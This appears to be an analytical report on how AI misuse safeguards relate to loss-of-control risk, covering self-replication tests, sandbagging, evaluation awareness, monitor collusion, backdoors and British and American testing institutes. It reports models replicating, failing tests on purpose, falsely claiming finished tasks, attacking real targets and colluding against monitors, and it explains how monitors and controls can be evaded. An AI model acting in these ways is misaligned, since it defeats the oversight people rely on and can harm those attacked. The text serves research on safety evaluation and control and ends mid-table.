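With the first model, the staff's disagreement hardly matters, because even the highest estimate gives a risk well below 1%. With the next model, loss of control could be a remote possibility or an emergency, depending on whose estimate is right. The staff need evidence on propensity to settle this, since the first factor is already close to 1 and more hacking tests won't help.

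Misuse is easier to handle at this stage because the developer already has a fair idea of how many criminals there are and can focus on improving safeguards.

Zero Energy puts the first factor close to 1 for the two Astra models when the task is breaking into a small network that nobody is watching, so the inability argument no longer works for them on that task. It might still work for a large network with a good security team, but a developer would have to test that.

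### Can models copy themselves?

Some capability tests are designed to study loss of control. AISI's *RepliBench* is a set of 20 tests for self-replication. To replicate itself, a model would need to get hold of its own weights, obtain money or computing power, install itself on new machines and keep its access to them while avoiding human control. In one test, the model has to fool a simple identity check with a fake photograph and a matching identity card.

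AISI tests these steps one by one, in a closed environment with simulated banks and cloud companies where possible. These tests are well suited to showing that a model cannot replicate, because a model that cannot do one of the steps probably cannot do the whole task. Passing every test would be weaker evidence that a model can replicate, because it would also have to do the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

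In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the tests. By summer 2025, according to AISI, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at the early steps, such as obtaining computing power, and weaker at installing themselves and staying in place. AISI concluded that models at the time were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

More recent experiments have combined some of the steps. In May 2026, Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported a test in which an agent had to find a flaw in a website, steal login details and use them to start a working copy on the machine it had broken into. The copy could then attack the next machine. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that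 Claude Opus 4 had succeeded in about 5% a year earlier.

Those high scores come from agents copying a different model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights on their own servers, so the agents could not copy themselves and instead copied Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download. To escape, Opus 4.6 would first have to get its own weights out of Anthropic, and the 81% doesn't measure its chances of doing that. Qwen models did copy their own weights in the test, but they succeeded less often, between 6% and 33% of the time depending on the version. The target machines also had deliberate flaws, and the researchers had told the agents to replicate, so the experiment measured their ability to replicate but not their propensity to do so.

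In October 2026, Anthropic published self-replication experiments with smaller models, which are easier to move between machines. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that models with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) could do many of the separate tasks but could not reliably complete the whole process. Stronger models did better. Mint's *AI Models May No Longer Need Data Centres To Self-Replicate* reports that GLM-5.2 replicated from start to finish in simplified tests, and that poorly secured household devices such as smart televisions were among the easiest targets. Anthropic suggested that if small models kept improving at their past rate, they could replicate on their own by the end of 2026.

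Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, called the work an interesting technical paper with some exaggeration by a company that sells AI. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but said nobody yet knows how likely it is. Their caution seems justified because real networks have defenders and the test networks were simple. Even so, models have completed a larger share of the process with each round of tests.

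Experts interviewed about Palisade's results for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about models acting on their own. But a criminal could also cause loss of control by downloading a small model and telling it to spread, because there would be no central server to switch off. Since a person would give the instruction, even a model with no tendency to misbehave could end up beyond anyone's control. For models that anyone can download, a capability test can therefore be a serious warning about loss of control before anyone has studied the model's propensities.

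### What if the model isn't trying?

A capability test measures a model's ability only if the model tries to succeed. Safety researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging", and even a small chance of it can greatly weaken the argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm.

The 2% in the invented example could come from the following calculation. Before the test, the evaluators think the model is as likely to be capable as not. A capable model that tries will fail only 2% of the time, while one that isn't capable will always fail. The model fails, so the chance that it is capable drops from 50% to about 2%.

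Suppose, though, that one capable model in ten would fail on purpose. The chance that a model that fails the test is capable is now about 11%, and if it is capable, there is an 85% chance that it failed deliberately. Models that hide their abilities may also be the most likely to attempt harm, so an evaluator who multiplied the 11% by an average propensity to attempt harm could still underestimate the risk of loss of control. The error matters less for misuse, because a criminal would also have to get the model to reveal what it can do.

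So far there is little sign that models sandbag, or fail tests on purpose, without being told to. AISI found that models can sandbag when instructed to, sometimes subtly enough to fool an automated monitor. It also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for models reasoning about failing on purpose and found none. In a few cases, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The search covered models released up to October 2025, and it would have missed any model that sandbagged without writing about it.

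AISI has also tried to detect sandbagging from a model's internal activity. This worked well on small models, but on a larger model doing a more complex task, both this method and monitoring the model's written reasoning became less accurate. One reason may be that models make more unintentional errors on hard tasks, which a monitor can misclassify as sandbagging.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort results even if the model has no plan to hide its abilities. In *RepliBench*, some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to finish the task. Others skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious, or claimed to have finished without doing anything. Each of these can count as a failure, so a low score may partly reflect reluctance rather than inability.

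Models can also mistake real targets for simulated ones. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes experiments in which an Anthropic model made this mistake and went on attacking the targets. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a model that behaves badly in an obvious simulation would behave well outside it.

A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't cast doubt on a high capability score. The Astra models got through the network in Zero Energy whether or not they knew it was a test. Awareness mainly weakens evidence that a model is safe, such as a low capability score or good behaviour on a propensity test. It affects propensity tests more, because evaluators can check a capability score by training the model on the task but have no similar way to check whether good behaviour is genuine.

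Making tests more realistic would help, but it can be dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute used to give models open internet access in hacking tests to see what they could do. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, after agents used that access against real people, the institute tightened the controls and began to monitor tests as they ran. Zero Energy ran with no internet access. That protects the public, but a model may find it easier to recognise a closed network as a test.

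### Could a misaligned model gain power?

Because propensity is so hard to measure, some people in the debate suggest assuming that a model is misaligned and asking whether it could stay in use and gain power. They think capability tests often reveal more about loss of control than alignment stress tests, in which researchers put a model under pressure to see whether it misbehaves. They argue that everyone already knows the alignment of current models is fragile, so another staged failure is about as informative as another jailbreak.

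This approach sets the formula's second factor to 1 and concentrates on the other two. That is a sensible precaution while the first factor is low, because a developer that can show its model is unable to hack, replicate or hide doesn't have to determine the model's goals. The approach also gives loss-of-control researchers a good reason to welcome tests built for misuse, including Zero Energy.

Assuming a propensity of 1 becomes very demanding once models are capable. Under that assumption, the risk of loss of control from the second invented model would be 29%, higher than the risk from misuse. A developer that took this figure seriously could not release the model without much stronger safeguards, and many developers would want evidence that the true propensity is lower, which would require the propensity tests that the argument set aside. Developers may indeed learn little from repeating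 the same kind of stress test, but a test that could distinguish a propensity of 0.001 from one of 0.5 would be more useful than any further hacking test.

Existing capability tests, such as those for hacking and replication, also reveal more about whether a misaligned model could gain power than about whether it could stay in use. Staying in use depends on whether the developer would notice what the model was doing and switch it off, and tests on a network without defenders cannot show that.

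## Which safeguards against misuse also work against a misaligned model?

AISI switched off the models' safeguards for Zero Energy, so the results don't show how well those safeguards would have worked. Developers built the standard safeguards mainly to stop malicious people. Some would also restrain a model that misbehaves on its own, but others depend on the adversary being a person.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of safeguards that apply while a model is in use, rates each safeguard only against a specified adversary. A safeguard may be good enough against ordinary users but inadequate against someone who can fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes). Fine-tuning can remove behaviors the developer trained into the weights, but it cannot remove a separate filter or an account limit unless the person also controls the provider's systems.

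Developers can ask the same question about the model itself:

| Safeguard | Whom it targets | What it has to stop if the model is the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights | A thief, who may be an employee | The model copying itself out of the company |
| Limits on access | A customer with bad intentions | The model abusing tools and permissions that staff gave it |
| Refusal training | A user who asks for help with something harmful | Harm that nobody asked for |
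| Filters on inputs and outputs | A user whose request gets past refusal training | Harmful steps in the middle of ordinary work |
| Monitoring of use | A customer who keeps trying | Rare misbehaviour by a model that may know about the monitor |

### Protecting the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can train away its safeguards, so Shah and colleagues include weight security in their plan against misuse. They would give employees access only to what they need while they need it, route all work through a narrow interface, and watch for signs that someone is copying the weights out. They also discuss hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while the model runs.

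Much of this would also work against a model that tries to get its own weights out, because an alarm on large transfers doesn't depend on who started the transfer. Shah and colleagues reuse the same principles in their plan for misalignment. They treat the model as an untrusted insider, with its own identity and permissions and a log of what it does.

But a misaligned model has advantages that a thief lacks. It already runs on the company's computers, and its work may include writing the software that protects them. Shah and colleagues expect that models will eventually escape from ordinary sandboxes, the closed environments in which engineers run untrusted software, because a sandbox relies on so much code that some of it will have flaws. They suggest cutting the model off from the network except for one narrow channel, and checking that channel's code with mathematical proof.

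Even perfect weight security only stops a model's weights from leaving the developer's servers. A misaligned model could still sabotage research or attack other companies from those servers. Weight security also doesn't help if anyone can download the model.

### Limits on access

Shah and colleagues propose that AI developers check who their customers are, as banks must. A developer could ask for identification and a statement of intended use, and reserve the most dangerous capabilities for people who pass. These checks don't address misalignment, because they examine the user and not the model. An honest virologist with an approved account could receive the same misaligned model as everyone else.

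The idea carries over better when developers apply it to the model's permissions. They can restrict a model more tightly than an employee, because it often does narrower work. Shah and colleagues suggest that a coding agent might manage with read-only internet access, plus permission to make changes on a short list of sites, which would be impractical for a human programmer. Such restrictions make agents less useful, however, since companies buy them to hand over whole tasks.

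Limits on fine-tuning protect against both misuse and misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) studies cases in which a little training on one narrow subject makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated ones. A customer of a fine-tuning service can end up with a broadly misaligned model without having access to the weights, and the provider may struggle to predict this from the training data.

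Kaczér and colleagues tested five ways a provider could change training to prevent the broad misalignment while still letting the model learn the customer's task. The most effective was mixing in ordinary training examples, chosen by comparing how well an aligned and a misaligned model predicted them. This defence doesn't require the provider to know whether the customer meant harm.

### Refusal training

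Developers train a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests with good refusals, or by showing it pairs of answers with the harmless one marked as better. This teaches the model how to respond when someone asks for help with something harmful. But if a user asks an agent to speed up a slow database and the agent gives itself new permissions along the way, there was no harmful request to refuse.

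Refusal training also depends on the model's own dispositions, which is a second weakness in this role. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that it changes a model only superficially compared with the original training.

Broader training might protect against both misuse and misalignment. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes small add-ons for a model with four billion parameters, trained on synthetic texts written around a constitution, a document that sets out how a model should behave. The add-ons helped the model resist jailbreaks and improved its results on tests of misalignment, although their training had included no jailbreaks or harmful requests.

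This is the most direct experimental evidence that any of these safeguards carries over from misuse to misalignment. The researchers note that the field has usually studied the two problems separately. However, the model was very small by current standards, and a more capable one might recognise the misalignment tests.

### Filters on inputs and outputs

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks what a user sends and what the model returns. An input filter has little to detect if the user is innocent. An output filter is more useful because it can catch a dangerous answer whatever caused it, and it doesn't depend on the main model behaving as intended.

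A developer could reuse the software that runs a misuse filter to monitor a misaligned model, but would need new examples to train the filter on. Developers train misuse filters on subjects such as weapons, where an expert can usually say what a forbidden answer looks like. A misaligned agent's harmful action may be one line in a long program, and a reviewer may need to understand the whole task to see why that line is harmful.

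Some of the underlying methods also apply to misalignment. One way to detect misuse is with a probe, a small program that uses little compute to check a model's internal activity for signs of harmful intent. Shah and colleagues also want misalignment monitors to use internal activity, which could reveal what the model's written output leaves out.

The response to an alarm also differs. A chatbot can end a suspicious conversation and, at worst, annoy a customer, but an agent may be in the middle of a task that it cannot safely abandon. Shah and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car heading for a wall, where stopping the agent from acting is not enough because somebody or something still has to steer. They suggest handing control to a less capable but more trusted system, but warn that it may not be able to manage what the first one started.

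### Monitoring of use

A monitor can miss most harmful requests and still stop a criminal. In his reply to O'Gara's post on adversarial robustness, Greenblatt imagined a biology service on which human auditors read the most suspicious 0.1% of requests. He supposed that a terrorist would need 100 answers, and that each dangerous request had only a 5% chance of reaching an auditor. The chance of catching the terrorist before the last request is then

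1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

The calculation relies on two features of human misuse. The criminal needs many answers, and the company can ban or report the person after catching one request.

A misaligned model may not need 100 attempts. If it could do serious damage in three steps, the same monitor would catch it only about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95^3). But one detection would reveal much more, because every customer is using copies of the same model. A model that often misbehaves would be caught quickly, so the dangerous case is a model that behaves well until a rare opportunity comes up.

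The calculation also assumes that each request has an independent chance of being detected. That assumption can fail badly if the monitor is itself a misaligned AI system, because it might let all the harmful steps through, which Shah and colleagues call collusion. One response is to use a monitor too weak to plan collusion. Another is to plant realistic examples of misbehaviour and check that the monitor reports them. Collusion only works if the monitor reliably stays silent, so even a monitor that reports half the cases would expose the model.

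Developers face a similar choice about what to show the monitor whether they are guarding against misuse or a misaligned model. Showing it everything gives a hostile user more ways to confuse it and a colluding model more ways to signal to it, but showing it too little leaves it unable to judge the material. Greenblatt encountered this problem in his research on AI control before he applied that work to bioterrorism, so in this case the method passed from loss-of-control research to misuse.

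Developers can train a model to resist a new jailbreak that a monitor detects, but they have to be more careful when the monitor detects the model misbehaving unprompted. Training the model against the monitor may then teach it to hide the behaviour rather than stop it. Shah and colleagues therefore advise developers to check a model with different techniques from the ones they used to train it.

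### Robustness and the supervision of stronger models

O'Gara's post connected robustness against criminals with scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise models whose work people cannot easily check. One approach is to train a model on the scores that a second, weaker AI system gives its answers.

Training pushes the stronger model towards answers the judge scores highly. If some bad answers fool the judge, training will tend to find them, and they will work on the judge as a jailbreak works on a chatbot, even if no person intends it. A judge that hostile inputs cannot fool would be valuable for supervision, and the same kind of robustness would make a filter harder for criminals to get past.

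Progress on making models withstand hostile inputs has been slow, however. O'Gara noted that after a decade of work and thousands of papers, the best image classifiers still failed on 3 in 10 pictures in a standard test that used a limited attack. Redwood Research tried to train a text classifier that would almost never miss a description of someone being injured. After the group published its results, one person took about 40 minutes to construct an obvious example that the classifier missed. Shah and colleagues cite later work in which training on hostile inputs became more effective as language models grew, but attacks remained easy to find.

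Greenblatt agreed that robustness would help but doubted that preventing misuse required much more of it. He thought companies could combine several imperfect monitors, check customers' identities and call the police. O'Gara replied that weak filters would leave too much for people to read. He estimated that paying people $5 an hour to check every message from a typical subscriber would cost $6.25 a month, out of a $20 subscription. Robust filters, he estimated, could cut the cost of monitoring by 90% or 99%. Greenblatt's plan avoids most of that cost because people read only a small fraction of the messages.

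If Greenblatt is right, work on misuse helps with misalignment less than one would expect, given that robustness matters for both. Identity checks, bans and the threat of prosecution are easy ways to deal with human criminals, but none of them works on a model. A company could use these measures to control misuse without solving the robustness problem.

### How much of the field's work should this be?

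Greenblatt ranked most misuse research below preventing an AI takeover, partly because he expected society to have some warning of misuse. He argued that large-scale hacking or manipulation through AI companies' own services would take a huge number of requests, so society would probably notice and restrict access before the damage became extreme. He made an exception for preventing the theft of model weights, which he thought was very useful.

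O'Gara answered that he had never called robustness the best choice for any particular person. He thought it should make up no more than 5% or 10% of the research safety-focused researchers were then producing. But he expected the field to grow to perhaps 10,000 people within the decade, and he worried that the few popular topics, mainly interpretability and scalable oversight, could not absorb them all. Greenblatt said he agreed with basically all of this.

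The two positions are closer than the argument about crowding out suggests. The main advocate of robustness research wanted a small share for it, which he justified by the growth he expected in the field. Neither person calculated the 5% or 10% from data, and the figures apply to one research topic, not to misuse work as a whole.

Another participant objected that they had left out politics, since governments would regulate dangerous models only if someone demonstrated the danger. Greenblatt agreed but said that tests of dangerous capabilities provide that demonstration and that building safeguards doesn't particularly help. Someone who values misuse work for its effect on governments therefore has a reason to fund evaluators before engineers who build filters.

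### Does the distinction make sense at all?

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo argues that anyone who tries hard to prevent misuse will end up doing much of the work needed to prevent misalignment. Monitoring users and monitoring models require much of the same infrastructure. He also compares deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well until it sees a chance to pursue other aims, with a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model. In both cases, some unusual input completely changes the model's behaviour.

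DeepMind's plan supports the comparison with backdoors. Shah and colleagues worry about a deceptive model that waits to misbehave until it receives an input its developers cannot produce, such as the answer to a mathematical problem that is easy to check but too hard for them to solve. As a possible remedy, they suggest latent adversarial training, which trains the model on artificial internal states that stand in for the missing input. They also recommend this technique as a defence against jailbreaks.

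Ngo's other comparison, between jailbreaks and messages that AI systems hide from people, is less convincing. A jailbreak gets round a model's training to refuse, so more robust training should help. But two systems may be colluding to pass a hidden message, and making the receiver harder to fool would not stop that. Shah and colleagues discuss measures against collusion that include rewording whatever passes between the systems and removing information the receiver doesn't need. These measures change what reaches the receiver, so they don't depend on the receiver being aligned.

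Ngo's second argument is about governance. He thinks military programmes have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, though people usually discuss these weapons as a danger from terrorists who get hold of freely available models. Governments will have powerful AI whether or not companies publish their models, so someone worried about states might favour publication to help with defence. Misalignment also varies in scale, because a rogue model on one remote server poses a different problem from one that an army uses everywhere. He would rather sort threats by the size of the actor, and he fears that AI safety could split politically between people who worry about small actors and those who worry about large ones.

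This is a good reason for governments not to treat misuse as a single problem, but it is less helpful to an engineer choosing safeguards. Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment because the measures against a bad person and a bad AI system "vary significantly", and the five safeguards above mostly support that distinction. An identity check is a sensible precaution against a terrorist group but useless against a misaligned model, even if both belong to the same "misaligned coalition".

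### When obedience is the problem

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that better alignment can make misuse of artificial general intelligence (AGI) worse. They define AGI as hypothetical AI that surpasses people in virtually all cognitive abilities. They argue that using AGI for a catastrophic plan would be extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, without alignment, because the system would have to follow instructions reliably over many steps.

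They apply this argument to particular techniques. Training on human feedback makes models more helpful and honest, which also makes their answers more useful to someone planning an attack. Training for harmlessness counters this, but people regularly find ways round it, and a little further training can undo it. Developers can also alter a model's internal activity to make it more honest or less inclined to seek power, but the same technique can do the reverse. Many safety researchers want models to accept correction, but whoever gains control of such a model can give it new aims.

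Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that a well-aligned model could in principle refuse to help criminals, if it serves the interests of everyone and not just its operators. In practice, they expect that partly successful alignment could be dangerous, because it could produce a model that follows instructions well enough to carry out a catastrophic plan but doesn't reliably recognise one.

Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intent. By that definition, a perfectly aligned model would refuse a malicious customer, which removes much of the conflict between alignment and preventing misuse. The remaining threats are people who steal the weights and the developers themselves. Weight security guards against theft, but a developer who wants to seize power falls outside this definition of misuse, even though Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider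 misuse by designers the most straightforward case.

Robustness, one of the remedies they recommend, makes a model's behaviour more stable without making the model more obedient. They mention only in a footnote that a perfectly robust system would also resist being redirected. That could make the system harder to correct if its developers had chosen its goals badly. Too much robustness against misuse could therefore increase the risk of loss of control.

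These arguments are mostly conceptual, and the two authors call their conclusion speculative. The arguments mainly cover how alignment research affects misuse, so they provide little evidence about the reverse effect. They do give alignment researchers a reason to want good misuse safeguards, because a criminal could do more with a better-aligned model.

### How much of DeepMind's plan serves both risks?

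The plan that Shah and colleagues published in April 2025 is a research agenda, not a record of what Google DeepMind had put into practice. It is still useful for judging how far misuse and misalignment overlap, because the same team set out measures for both.

Red-teaming is one of the clearest safeguards that misuse and misalignment work share. In a misuse exercise, the red team plays a malicious user and tries to get something dangerous out of the model. In a control evaluation, which tests for misalignment risks, the team instead prompts or trains the model to attempt harm and checks whether the surrounding safeguards stop it. Shah and colleagues describe control evaluations as an extension of misuse red-teaming. A company with an experienced misuse team would already have many of the people and tools it needs to run them. Even so, Shah and colleagues say that using security measures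 against misaligned AI is especially new, and they expect their thinking about it to change significantly.

However, the plans start with different steps. For misuse, the team first tests whether a model can cause severe harm and adds safeguards if it can. For misalignment, the team first has to find a way to tell good work from bad when the model is more capable than the people checking it. One proposal is to have two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers for a human judge. The misuse plan has no equivalent step, because experts can usually recognise the dangerous information that the safeguards are meant to keep from criminals.

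The difference also appears in the arguments a developer could make that a model is safe. Against misuse, it can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause harm or that its safeguards have withstood attacks. Both arguments have counterparts for misalignment, but Shah and colleagues add two more: that training gave the model the right incentives, and that researchers understand its workings well enough to certify it. They say the field is far from being able to make the last argument, and a company could carry out the entire misuse plan without getting much closer to it.

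## Did government testing bodies take up loss of control?

Governments, like companies, can extend a programme against misuse to cover models that misbehave on their own, or leave it as it is. Britain and the United States each have an institute that tests advanced AI for its use in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. The British institute, AISI, now also does substantial work on loss of control. The American institute received instructions in June 2025 that left the subject out, and a year later it stopped publishing its assessments of models. This difference suggests that capacity built for misuse does not carry over to loss of control by itself.

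### Loss of control in AISI's founding remit

The British government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out four areas for early tests:

- dual-use capabilities, meaning those that could help malicious people with cybercrime, weapons or disinformation
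- societal impacts, such as bias, manipulation and effects on democracy
- the safety and security of AI systems, including whether their safeguards withstand attack
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene

The department wanted to look at both "abilities and tendencies" that might lead to loss of control. It also thought AISI might track how much AI systems could help build more powerful ones.

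AISI therefore took up loss of control from the start, alongside misuse. People in government were already worried about both. In her foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, quoted the line "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously" from the mathematician I.J. Good, who in the 1960s had speculated about machines that design better machines.

Misuse still supplied the best argument for having the new institute inside government. The department wrote that only governments could run tests related to national security, since these require very sensitive knowledge. For the other tests, it argued that companies were mostly checking their own models and nobody outside could verify the results. This argument was weaker, because a university or a charity could have done the verification. Loss-of-control research may thus have gained a place in government partly because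 weapons research needed one.

After almost eight months of operation, including its time as a taskforce, the AI Safety Institute reported that it had 23 technical researchers and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. In April 2024 it tested publicly available models in four areas, which the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* lists as cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. Only the last mainly concerns loss of control.

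### What the new name changed

Peter Kyle, who succeeded Donelan as technology secretary after the change of government in July 2024, gave AISI its present name on 14 February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he described three subjects of AISI's research: how AI could assist with chemical and biological weapons, help people commit cyberattacks, and undermine human control. He also said that losing control of advanced systems, particularly artificial general intelligence, would be catastrophic.

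Most of the new resources Kyle announced were for work on misuse. A criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the Ministry of Defence's laboratory would help assess what models could do in the sciences. He announced no new team for loss of control. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons technology committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the new name by pointing to weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He mentioned risks "from the models themselves" near the end of the letter, among future dangers.

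In *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, Thian interpreted the change as a move away from reliable and ethical AI and towards fighting crime. That is about half right. Kyle told the committee that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of his department would handle. Bias had been part of the societal work in the 2023 plan, so the renaming did narrow what "safety" meant, by removing research on fairness from it. Loss of control remained among the listed risks, though usually at the end. In *AI Security Institute*, a government answer in the House of Lords in October 2025, Lloyd (2025) listed cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and, last, risks from autonomous systems.

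### What AISI did about loss of control

AISI's work is better evidence than ministers' lists, because a body can be given a remit without acting on it. Misuse testing certainly continued. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) described four AISI experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they turned to an algorithm of their own.

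The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas, alongside cyber misuse and safeguards. It built the self-replication tests in *RepliBench* and searched its records for models that failed tests on purpose. In May 2026 it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee and what might cause that.

The AI Security Institute also tests the alignment of companies' models. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services on which the real target relies.) This was a propensity evaluation, which tests what a model tends to do, so a model could be an excellent hacker and still pass. The institute lists the study under its red team. Since red teams also attack safeguards against misuse, this is a small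 sign that its work on misuse and its work on loss of control share people or skills.

Misuse work can also accidentally produce evidence about loss of control. That summer, AISI's hacking tests had revealed unauthorised actions by agents, which the tests were not designed to find. An institute without a hacking programme would not have seen them.

Officials have been less clear about what they mean by loss of control. In early 2026 the government was asked in Parliament how it defined the term and whether all departments used the same definition. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) that AISI was studying models' ability to evade human control and their propensity for misaligned actions, but he gave no definition.

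### The Alignment Project

AISI's largest announced commitment to the subject is the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that it launched in summer 2025. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund exceeded £27 million by 20 February 2026, when it awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. Recipients can also get computing power and advice from AISI's scientists. The department planned to open a second round in summer 2026.

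Much of this work would fit badly in a misuse programme, because alignment remains a problem even if every user is honest. The advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research.

Only part of the £27 million is new public money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian and Australian governments' research bodies, and several charitable funds. Supporters of carry-over can fairly say that a government institute known for testing drew companies into funding external alignment research. How much the field gained depends on what the donors would have done otherwise. A charitable fund that already specialises in AI safety might have given the same sum to similar researchers, but Amazon Web Services seems less likely to have done so.

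The project is the strongest evidence that misuse work did not crowd out loss-of-control research at AISI, at least in absolute terms. It is of little help in judging whether misuse teams were taking researchers from AISI's own control and alignment teams. Yearly headcounts for each team would help, but ministers' statements give only totals.

### Narrower instructions in Washington

The US AI Safety Institute began under President Biden within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. In late 2024 the institute formed a taskforce to coordinate national-security testing across government.

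In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and did not include loss of control among the examples. The department did ask CAISI to look for backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour, but only in the AI systems of America's adversaries. Taken literally, this told staff to check whether Chinese models were secretly working against their users, but did not tell them to check American models for the same behaviour.

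The words "such as" and "demonstrable" left some room to include loss of control. In June 2025 an official could reasonably have said that nobody had demonstrated a serious loss of control outside a laboratory. That became much harder to say after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A mandate of this kind can therefore cover loss of control eventually, but only after something has gone wrong, by which time much of the benefit of preparing is lost.

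Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw no retreat. He welcomed what he called the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, MacKenzie reported for the group. The national-security part of that mission did continue, and by May 2026 the testing taskforce had members from more than ten agencies, according to NIST.

The centre had different troubles in 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and the article attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. In May the Department of Commerce took down a section of its website about agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June the administration stopped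 the centre from publishing its assessments. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

By November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* cites two former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would soften the centre's findings, while others thought the arrangement might bring it more attention and money.

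CAISI, the American centre, may be doing loss-of-control research, but the halt in publication makes it hard for outsiders to tell. Transformer's sources said that the centre was still testing frontier models and doing research, and its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. Its work has had little visible effect on companies. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

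### The American definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026 the American centre returned to the subject in public. By then the government had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order had directed agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the name doesn't mean the centre now studies only systems far beyond human ability.

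It issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency. NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* lists the document under that date. The voluntary guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and in doing so compromise the rules or security measures that keep them to their task or under human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

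An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its files, and the agent reads a web page containing a criminal's hidden order to send those files away. If the agent obeys, this is an attack on the agent and not in itself a control incident. The action would count as uninstructed if the agent sent the files away because it decided this would help with the task.

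This definition neatly separates misuse from misalignment, but it excludes one of the worst cases in which they overlap. If a criminal told a small model to copy itself across the internet, the spread would fall outside the definition because the model was following an instruction, even if nobody could stop it. The definition is also much broader than loss of control as Bengio and colleagues use the term, because it includes control incidents that operators might end within minutes.

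The guidance is the best American evidence for the carry-over claim. The agencies that wrote it were already experts in computer intrusions, and they took a concept from that field and reversed it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a wider plan to revise NIST's standard guide to computer-security incidents, with one part on cyberattacks involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The plan grew out of a NIST workshop in May 2026, which had more than 400 participants and took place before the Hugging Face attack. The incidents of that summer therefore probably added urgency to work that had already started.

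The timing also shows that expertise was not enough without a mandate. Well before October 2026, the centre had staff who understood misalignment and partners who understood intrusions.

### Staff and money

Two reports of the American testing body's budget differ because one includes a loan and the other doesn't. The Associated Press gives $10 million a year, which is what Congress appropriates. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026 because it adds half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The loan is spread over two years.

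The comparisons with Britain differ for the same reason. The Associated Press says the American centre gets about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies about $80 million for AISI. Transformer says AISI has almost six times as much as the American centre, which implies a little under $90 million. The two accounts therefore roughly agree on AISI's budget.

| | AISI | American centre |
|---|---|---|
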